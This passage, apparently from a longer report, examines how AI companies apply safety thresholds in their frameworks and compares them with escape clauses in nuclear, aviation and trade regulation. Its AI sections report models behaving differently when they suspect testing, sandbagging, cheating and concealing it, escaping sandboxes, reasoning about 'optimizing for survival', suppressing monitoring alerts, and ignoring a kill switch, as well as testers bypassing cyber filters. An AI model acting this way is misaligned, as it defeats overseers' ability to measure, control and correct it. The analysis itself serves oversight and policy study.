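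Outsiders can check little of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

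Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, it estimated progress at 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling of the pace, since 32 of its 100 re-estimates of the trend were 2 or more.

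The disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof. Anthropic would pass OSHA's test for a citation, because the lower confidence limit, 1.62, is below 2. It would fail if it instead had to be 95 per cent confident that it was below the threshold. The policy does not set a confidence level. Since crossing this threshold calls for stronger safeguards against a possible catastrophe, the second rule seems more suitable, although it would also cause more false alarms.

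The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to say it had now determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card was about one model and the prospectus was about the direction of the company's research.

They are compatible, but the card was an odd place to judge whether the pace of progress had doubled, because that is a fact about a company rather than any one of its models. The words "or expect" also meant that a verdict based only on current models was incomplete. In the same card, Anthropic acknowledged that its recent scores fitted a lasting change in the rate of progress better than the one-time jump it had previously reported. With an estimate of 1.88 and no sign of a slowdown, it would have been hard to argue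 against expecting 2. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### Margins and early warnings

A company can allow for uncertainty in test scores by acting before a model reaches the threshold, as employers must when benzene exposure reaches half the limit. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a safety margin by requiring a model to be far enough from a dangerous capability that one with six times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would still lack it. The policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so the margin was wider than the gap between tests.

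A margin measured in compute runs out sooner when progress is faster. At Anthropic's illustrative pace of ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. At 81-fold a year, it lasts about five months, which halves the time to prepare the safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right margin, and its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that margin.

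A safety margin is hard to set for test scores because a model with half the score needed to cross a threshold may be one small improvement away from it, whereas half the benzene limit is half as much benzene. An uncertain margin is still useful, and when testers cannot say how much room they need, it is safer to leave more. A margin stated as a multiple also gives outsiders more to check than an informal estimate does.

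A company can also set a separate, lower level at which it investigates further. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply those safeguards. The current policy suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated AI research, but it does not define any.

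Somebody also has to recognise an early warning in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

Safeguards can have margins too. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it temporarily widened the margin on its cyberattack filters, so that they blocked requests less similar to dangerous ones. A wider margin makes the filters harder to get around but also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, than with the previous version, and says the safeguards are equally robust. If so, better filters have reduced the amount of harmless work that the margin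 blocks, but we can't tell from the number of blocks alone whether Anthropic has also narrowed the margin.

### Models that suspect a test

More trials reduce random error, but they do not correct for a model behaving differently during tests. Zou similarly found that air was cleaner on days when monitors ran, and taking more samples on those days would not have revealed the pollution on other days.

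Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of the tasks it identifies as possible tests and in 10 per cent of other tasks. If it identifies 80 per cent of evaluations as possible tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent. If it identifies only 5 per cent of real tasks that way, the rate in use will be about 9.6 per cent. Running ten thousand evaluations would make the 2.8 per cent estimate very precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

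The bias can also affect capability scores. A model will look less capable than it is if it infers the purpose of a test and deliberately does badly on a dangerous task. If a model works out how the scoring program operates, it may look more capable, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR counted its cheating as success.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It had tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside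 the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of all the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

An improvement that large probably reflects some real change in behaviour, but part of it could come from the model's greater suspicion that it is being tested. Stated suspicion is an imperfect measure, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently. Besides testing, Anthropic monitors training, reviews transcripts of internal use and studies the model's internal workings. Transcripts of real work are especially useful because they show what the model does when nobody has set up a test.

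METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. It was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

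## What have AI companies done when a model reached or neared a threshold?

A score such as Anthropic's 1.88 matters because of what the company would have to do if it concluded that its model had reached the threshold. Since 2024, several developers have reached or neared a threshold and have had to decide what their own frameworks required. Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from the companies themselves.

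### Three days late

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest tests three days late. It said its testers had used the extra days to draw out the models' abilities more fully. It then extended the interval to six months so that they would not have to rush.

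The three-day delay was trivial, and the explanation is believable, since a hurried test can easily miss an ability. But the remedy was much larger than the problem. A two-week grace period would have covered the delay, whereas the new interval allows every test to come three months later. If a developer scales up ninefold a year, the pace Anthropic uses as an illustration, it scales up about 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six.

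In another lapse, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its 2023 policy named for measuring how well a model could work on its own. It used tasks it considered better but did not amend the policy, and it thought the text was ambiguous about whether it had to. The company judged that none of its lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules, whereas a water regulator that received late samples would probably have asked only for better tracking.

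### Rules that changed close to their use

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard shortly before applying it for the first time. The standard is a set of protections against the theft of a model's weights, which Anthropic's policy required for models above certain capability thresholds. It already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees under a government's control. On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Eight days later it activated the standard for Claude Opus 4.

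Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the list of attackers helps define a security standard, just as the choice of worker helps define an exposure limit. The change removed the requirement to guard against a skilled engineer who decided on his own to steal the weights. One practical reason for the exclusion is that the people who build a model need access to it and are very hard to stop. That was equally true when Anthropic wrote the standard, so the timing suggests that the company adjusted the text to what it could achieve. It does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the older version, and the company was applying the standard only as a precaution.

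Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

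Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. It had promised such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle a close call, because the report covered much of the same ground as an affirmative case. Two weeks later, however, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which based the new threshold for automated research on a doubled pace of progress, so the company no longer had to decide whether its next model could do a junior researcher's job.

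In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". A revision with that aim could make the threshold stricter or looser. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of the policy, so readers can compare the wording. Scoring the current models against both the old and the new text would be even more useful, because it would show whether the revision had moved any model across the threshold. METR did something similar when it reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three rules for treating cheating.

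Other companies have explained their changes less fully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework in August omitted those thresholds. The draft was not binding, so xAI broke no rule by removing them. But xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

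Google DeepMind made its threshold for automated AI research vaguer. One version of its framework referred to substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version refers only to "historical rates", without a multiple or dates. Critics could challenge Anthropic's 1.88 because the company's policy contained a 2 to compare it with, but Google DeepMind's framework no longer includes such a number.

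Stelling and colleagues accept that such edits may reflect learning, or may change only what a company publishes rather than what it does, but they object that outsiders cannot tell which unless the company records its reasons. They credit Anthropic with explaining version 3.0 at length, even though that version removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. California's SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

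### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public allegation of a breach came within weeks. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February. This was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, its level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

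OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had the abilities of a High model. But the model had passed OpenAI's threshold on each of three tests, so the company could not rule it out and applied the safeguards for a High model. In one test, GPT-5.3-Codex completed the attack in 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted even one success in 16 attempts as a pass, which makes the test more likely to find the ability.

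OpenAI's safeguards against misuse included filters that monitored conversations, and identity checks for people who often asked for advanced hacking help. The UK's AI Security Institute took about 10 hours to write a message that got past the filters. With up to 200 attempts per request, it obtained prohibited answers to 78 per cent of a set of requests. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance below 1 per cent would be enough to produce that result. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected to detect and ban people who got through.

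The dispute was about a different set of safeguards, those against misbehavior by the model itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group alleged that once a model was rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

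OpenAI replied that the additional safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. In the system card, it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring the safeguards regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

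OpenAI's reading makes sense as a matter of design, because a model would probably need to work unsupervised for a long time to copy itself out of the company or sabotage a research programme, and hacking skill alone would not be enough. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but nobody yet knows whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

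OpenAI's position has a weakness even if its reading is correct. The company treated its inability to rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability as a reason to apply safeguards, but treated the lack of a demonstrated ability in autonomy as a reason not to, even though its evidence on autonomy was poorer. In the same document, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The missing test counted in OpenAI's favour, whereas the revised coliform rule counts a missing repeat sample against the water supplier.

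The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. According to Nolan, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI's system card says the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached a dangerous level of autonomy, but the claim that it had not is just as hard to test, because OpenAI had not stated what level would count as dangerous.

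OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model was inclined to act against the company. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found low rates of deception overall, but the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning included "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

### What California has done

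California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February, and the state had taken no public action on the complaint by mid-November. It did act on the Hugging Face break-in, which had fallen outside SB 53's reporting rules. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced that Bonta was also demanding information about other security incidents.

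On 16 November Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test in a flawed environment models it knew were dangerous. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and quotes Bonta as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had investigated the incident openly.

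In the suit, Bonta also calls OpenAI's public promises about safety deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not ruled on the allegations. If it agrees with him, a developer's promises could bind the developer under ordinary consumer law, even when no model has crossed a threshold and nobody has been hurt.

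Later events showed that the Midas Project had drawn attention to a real gap in the February dispute, whoever was right about the wording. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written that its monitoring of models used inside the company was asynchronous, reviewing actions after they had happened. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet its own requirements for internal safeguards. Five months later, in July, OpenAI agents running on different models spent days attacking another company. In October, the Associated Press reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

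### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the High level, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet its strengthened controls.

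OpenAI classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities.

Of these episodes, this one came closest to a threshold working as intended. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to act, stopped work that lacked the right protection and held back the abilities that had caused the concern. But it made a release less than four weeks after the first public warning, and it decided for itself that the new safeguards were good enough. Such restrictions depend on the filters that enforce them, and a determined tester had bypassed the filters on GPT-5.3-Codex within a working day or two.

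### Work stopped without a clear duty to stop

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. This suggests that companies don't always use footnotes and clarifications to weaken a threshold before it constrains them.

OpenAI stopped training again in September. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* links that pause to an agent that got past several safeguards and did not respond when staff activated a "kill switch". OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its instructions in internal tests.

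OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship product, even though no capability threshold clearly required it to. The problem was the model's conduct rather than a new level of ability, and OpenAI could have argued, as it had in February, that the framework's conditions did not apply. Anthropic similarly decided to delay training its next model, although no competitor had agreed to wait.

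OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. The August and September pauses came after its agents had broken out, and by the end of September it faced a state subpoena. Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. A company in that position has legal and commercial reasons to be careful, which may fade when public attention does. The company also decides when a voluntary pause ends, whereas an employer that exceeds the limit on workers' benzene exposure remains in breach until the exposure falls.

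The episodes also differ in timing. Pausing after an incident may prevent another, but a threshold is supposed to prompt action before any incident happens. By that measure, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was the better decision, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public could use the model.

### Scoring the frameworks

These cases involve only a few companies, chosen because something went wrong or drew attention. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues took a more systematic approach and scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted parts. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100 per cent, if the provision was exemplary. They gave lower scores for "we may consider" than for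 "we will". One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Highest score | Best provisions of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
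| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. That score is 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap between this score and the median is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices such as risk committees and internal audit from banks. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where no company scored well. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Scores were lower still for precautions against losing control of a model, with a median of 6 per cent.

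The scores are low partly because of the benchmark, which the researchers describe as aspirational. AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. The scoring also requires judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

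A more serious limitation is that the scores measure whether a framework contains a provision, not whether the provision is any good. Meta scored 27 per cent for analysing risks, one percentage point behind OpenAI, although Meta's main threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that covers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent overall, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21 per cent.

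High scores also don't predict fewer reported problems. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, and their lapses and disputes are the best documented. One reason is that specific promises are easier to break. Anthropic missed a deadline by three days, which was possible only because it had set one, whereas nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate". A critic who counted only known breaches would therefore favor companies with vague frameworks.

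### Who checks

Such a count would also reward secrecy. The public knows about Anthropic's late tests because the company looked for its own lapses and published them. Most of its peers have no comparable process. According to Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's, don't mention internal audit of AI risks. Anthropic commits to an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic applied its security standard in May 2025 without considering whether the new footnote was wise.

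G42 has the strongest commitment to outside audits, with a yearly check of its compliance. None of the twelve promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. This is a problem in practice, since OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about the pace of its research.

Anthropic has since strengthened its internal checks. In February 2026 it gave employees more ways to report suspected breaches of the policy and to raise informal questions about them. In April, according to Anthropic, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewer. The Trust's approval matters because a company that picks its own reviewer can avoid the harshest critics, but the Trust can choose not to use these powers.

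The law could let someone outside the company judge its conduct, but the penalties under SB 53 are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold and a smaller share for larger companies. European fines for carmakers can reach hundreds of millions of euros. Bonta's suit against OpenAI seeks much more than SB 53 allows. According to the Associated Press, he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous.

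## Which conditional clauses have kept a limit's strength?

The AI company that benefits from a competitor clause also decides when it applies, much as European carmakers decided when their engines needed protection. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used stricter conditional clauses for decades. Economists have also worked out when a limit is better with an escape clause.

### Commitment and flexibility

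A rule-maker usually knows less about a party's circumstances than the party does, and has reason to expect the party to go further than it should. A strict limit prevents that, but it also applies in the rare cases when exceeding it would do more good than harm. Halac and Yared (2014) studied this trade-off in government budgets. Governments tend to overspend because they give too much weight to the present, but no fiscal constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best.

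*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) models a rule-maker that can pay to check the party's claims. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The party may choose any level up to the threshold without asking. To go higher, it must request a check, and it then gets the level that its true circumstances justify. For example, a factory with a threshold of 100 units might ask for 130 but get 115 because the inspector finds that this is all it needs.

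When checks cost more, the best rule may require them only for a middle range of requested departures from the limit and leave some larger ones unchecked. The reasoning is that only a party in real difficulty would want a very large departure. That is doubtful for pollution, since a factory that saves money by emitting more may want a large departure at any time.

The model assumes that the party wants more than the rule-maker does, that a check always reveals the truth, that the rule-maker cannot charge for going higher, and that it will carry out the checks it has promised. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) points out, for a related model, that the rule-maker must commit to costly checks even though they never catch anyone lying, because the prospect of a check deters false claims. In practice, an agency whose checks never find anything is vulnerable to budget cuts, and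 false claims may return once the checks stop.

### What the clause should cost its user

A charge can also prevent overuse, even if nobody checks. Suppose complying with a limit costs a party 2 in normal times and 20 in an emergency, and the fine for a breach is 10.

| Rule | Normal times | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Free clause, no checks | Uses the clause (0 instead of 2) | Uses the clause (0 instead of 20) |
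| Clause with a charge of 8 | Complies (2 instead of 8) | Uses the clause (8 instead of 20) |
| No clause | Complies (2 instead of 10) | Breaches (10 instead of 20) |

The party exceeds the limit in an emergency under all three rules. A party that pays 8 to use the clause tells the regulator it is exceeding the limit, and the regulator can demand other precautions in return, whereas a party that breaches the rule has a reason to hide it.

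The charge has to be more than 2 and less than the expected fine. If the regulator catches only half of all breaches, the expected fine is 5, and a party in an emergency would rather breach secretly than pay 8.

A clause is worth having only if relaxing the limit does less harm than enforcing it. Suppose relaxing the limit causes harm of 13, emergencies come one year in ten, and compliance costs 2 in an ordinary year and 20 in an emergency. A fine large enough to force compliance every year then costs society an average of 3.8 a year (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20). The clause with a charge costs 3.1 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 13), excluding the charge itself because somebody else receives it. The free clause costs 13. If the harm were 30, the clause with a charge would cost 4.8, more than forcing compliance every year, and the rule-maker should allow no exceptions.

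Checking whether each applicant faces a real emergency could replace the charge. If only parties in a real emergency applied, a check would be worthwhile at any cost below 7, which is the 20 that compliance costs minus the 13 of harm. A check would also catch an old plant that spends 9 on compliance even in normal times. That plant would pay the charge of 8 every year, because a charge sorts parties by what compliance costs them rather than by whether they face an emergency.

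A low charge can also weaken prevention. If emergencies occur in two years out of ten, and maintenance costing 1 a year would halve that, a charge of 8 means maintenance saves the party only 0.6 a year (0.1 × (8 − 2)). That is less than it costs, so the party skips it. With a charge of 13, equal to the harm, maintenance saves 1.1 a year and is worth doing. The expected fine would then also have to be above 13.

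Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, reached a similar conclusion about trade agreements, which governments sign without knowing how strongly their own industries will later demand protection. In their model, if the penalty for using an escape clause is too small, countries use the clause repeatedly and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too severe, a country hit by a severe shock abandons the agreement. A moderate penalty lets the country suspend its obligations briefly and then return to compliance. Countries accept the penalty voluntarily because they want others to trust them later, so the institution's main job is to tell the other members which countries have accepted it.

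The trade record fits the theory fairly well. A country that used the main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation, and countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which carried no such duty, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. The escape clause also demanded the strictest proof of injury, so the duty to compensate may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that attaching a suitable burden to a clause does little good if countries can use an easier alternative. In the 1990s negotiators acted on that idea by banning one alternative, informal deals in which exporters "voluntarily" limited their sales, and by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of an escape-clause measure.

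Arms control treaties seldom have temporary escape clauses, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner think such clauses are rare because leaders face fewer domestic surprises over weapons than over trade. The arithmetic above suggests another possible reason, that even a brief breach of an arms treaty may do more harm than the clause would save.

### Reactors with a safety system out of service

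The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes standard operating limits for Westinghouse reactors. These include a few safety limits, such as those on fuel temperature and cooling water pressure. If operators exceed a safety limit while the reactor is running, they must get back within it and stop the chain reaction within an hour.

Most of the text consists of limiting conditions for operation, which set out the equipment that has to work and the readings that have to stay in range. These are more forgiving. When a senior operator determines that a condition is not met, a clock starts, and the licence states what the plant must do and by when. If one control rod is out of line with its group, for example, operators must:

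- confirm within an hour that they could still shut the reactor down with a margin to spare, or start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons;
- cut power to 75 per cent or less within two hours;
- check the shutdown margin again every 12 hours;
- reassess the plant's safety analysis within five days.

If operators miss any of these deadlines, they have six hours to stop the chain reaction. If the licence provides no specific remedy, the default requires them to begin a shutdown within one hour, stop the chain reaction within seven, and reach a cold shutdown within 37.

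Several provisions stop a plant from extending the time it has to respond to a problem. NRC explains that operators may call off a default shutdown if time remains to complete another action, but that time is counted from when the problem began, not from when they called off the shutdown. If a second component fails while the first is under repair, the plant gets at most 24 extra hours, and less if the time allowed for the second component ends sooner.

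A plant could still run for a long time with some equipment out of service if different parts failed in turn, each with its own time limit. Some licences therefore also limited the total time since the plant first failed to meet a condition. Reactor owners asked NRC to remove that second limit in the Technical Specification Task Force's *Eliminate Second Completion Times Limiting Time From Discovery of Failure To Meet*, arguing that it caused unnecessary actions. The standard text now relies on each plant's administrative controls to prevent such successive failures from extending the total time, which is weaker protection because the plant runs those controls itself.

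Regulators can also lengthen the time allowed for repairs. In one notice, the NRC offered plants of another design a model amendment that extended the time allowed to fix one broken train (an independent set of pumps and valves) of the containment spray system from 72 hours to seven days. The system sprays water inside the reactor building to cool it after an accident. An extension like this may be sound engineering, since a rushed repair carries its own risks. But it also means a plant has to ask for fewer exceptions, so a low count of exceptions does not by itself show that a limit has kept its strength.

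### Asking for more time

A repair sometimes takes longer than the licence allows, but shutting the reactor down may not be the safest response, because moving between full power and shutdown carries its own risks. The plant can then ask NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, a promise not to enforce a particular condition for a short time. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Appendix F Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) requires the plant to show that it could not reasonably have avoided the situation, that it understands the cause, and that there is no time to change the licence in the ordinary way. The plant must also take compensatory measures, such as posting fire watches or stopping other maintenance. The head of the NRC region decides, with the agreement of headquarters, after NRC staff have assessed the risk themselves.

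Under the guidance's numerical test, the extra time may add no more than 5 in 10 million to the probability of damage to the reactor core, although a plant may offer a well-reasoned qualitative argument instead. If the broken equipment raises the frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 4 in 100,000, the added risk over five days is 0.00003 × 5/365, or about 4.1 in 10 million, so the plant passes. It would fail after about six days. If the increase in frequency were ten times as large, the plant would have less than 15 hours.

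Requests for more than five days should be rare, and no request may take a plant beyond a safety limit. NRC will not grant one for planned maintenance, after a violation has occurred, or when it has refused a licence change on the same technical grounds. If NRC has not decided by the time the time limit expires, the plant must comply with its licence. Under the Senate's bill on prescribed burns, by contrast, an official's failure to respond would count as approval.

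The guidance uses the phrase "no net increase" in risk less strictly. It defines this as staying within the risk a plant normally accepts during routine maintenance, which is not zero.

NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 20 notices in 2003 and between zero and 11 a year from 2004 to 2024. The 69 entries for those 21 years average about one per reactor every 30 years. Texas plants use the breakdown clause far more often, though a refinery breakdown and a reactor repair are very different events. Wolf Creek, a Kansas plant with one reactor, has the most entries, with nine of the 69.

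Only two of the entries, one of them for Wolf Creek, are marked as refusals. NRC may be lenient, but its staff also discuss problems informally with plants before any request, and a plant that gives up at that stage does not appear in the entries. Plants that have adopted risk-based time limits should also need fewer notices. In a review completed in 1995, NRC staff judged that the policy was technically sound and needed only clearer guidance.

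EFMR, a group that monitors reactors in Pennsylvania, includes a critic's slides in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*. The critic accepts that discretion notices rest on a formal, structured analysis but complains that NRC tolerates other kinds of non-compliance without such an analysis.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows the danger of extending a safety deadline. In 2001 NRC wanted plants at risk of cracks in their reactor lids to inspect the lids by the end of the year, and its staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. But the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Weeks later, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. The delay was negotiated outside the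 procedure for discretion notices, so the case supports the value of that procedure.

### Aircraft with broken equipment

An airline could hardly operate if it had to ground an aircraft for every broken reading light, so regulators approve a master minimum equipment list for each type of aircraft. The list identifies the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without them. Each airline draws up its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. An item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list has to work.

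When something breaks, the crew or mechanics look it up in the list, record the fault, label the item and carry out any procedure the list requires. Many Boeing 737s, for instance, may fly with one of their two air-conditioning units out of order if they stay at or below 25,000 feet, where a loss of cabin pressure is easier to survive. The list also sets a repair deadline for each item by category. The airline has three days to repair a category B item, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day of discovery. Each category A item has its own limit. After the deadline, the aircraft may not fly until the airline has repaired the item or obtained an extension.

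European rules let an airline with an approved procedure extend most of these deadlines once, by no more than the original period, so a ten-day item can remain broken for at most 20 days. The airline may extend a deadline only when events beyond its control have prevented the repair, and it must notify the authority. The rule expressly forbids using extensions as a normal way of managing repairs. Unlike the NRC, aviation authorities do not generally publish a running list of extensions, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well airlines comply.

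Minimum equipment lists work less well when a fault is a symptom of another problem. In August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 people. The pilots had not extended the flaps, and the alarm meant to warn them did not sound. Earlier that day, mechanics had found a temperature probe's heater running on the ground, when it should have been off. They disconnected it and released the aircraft under the minimum equipment list. One relay served both the heater and the take-off alarm, so the heater fault may have been a symptom of the failure that silenced the alarm. If the mechanics had been required to understand the cause before using the clause, as in NRC's guidance, their search might have led them to the relay.

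### Promises of equal safety

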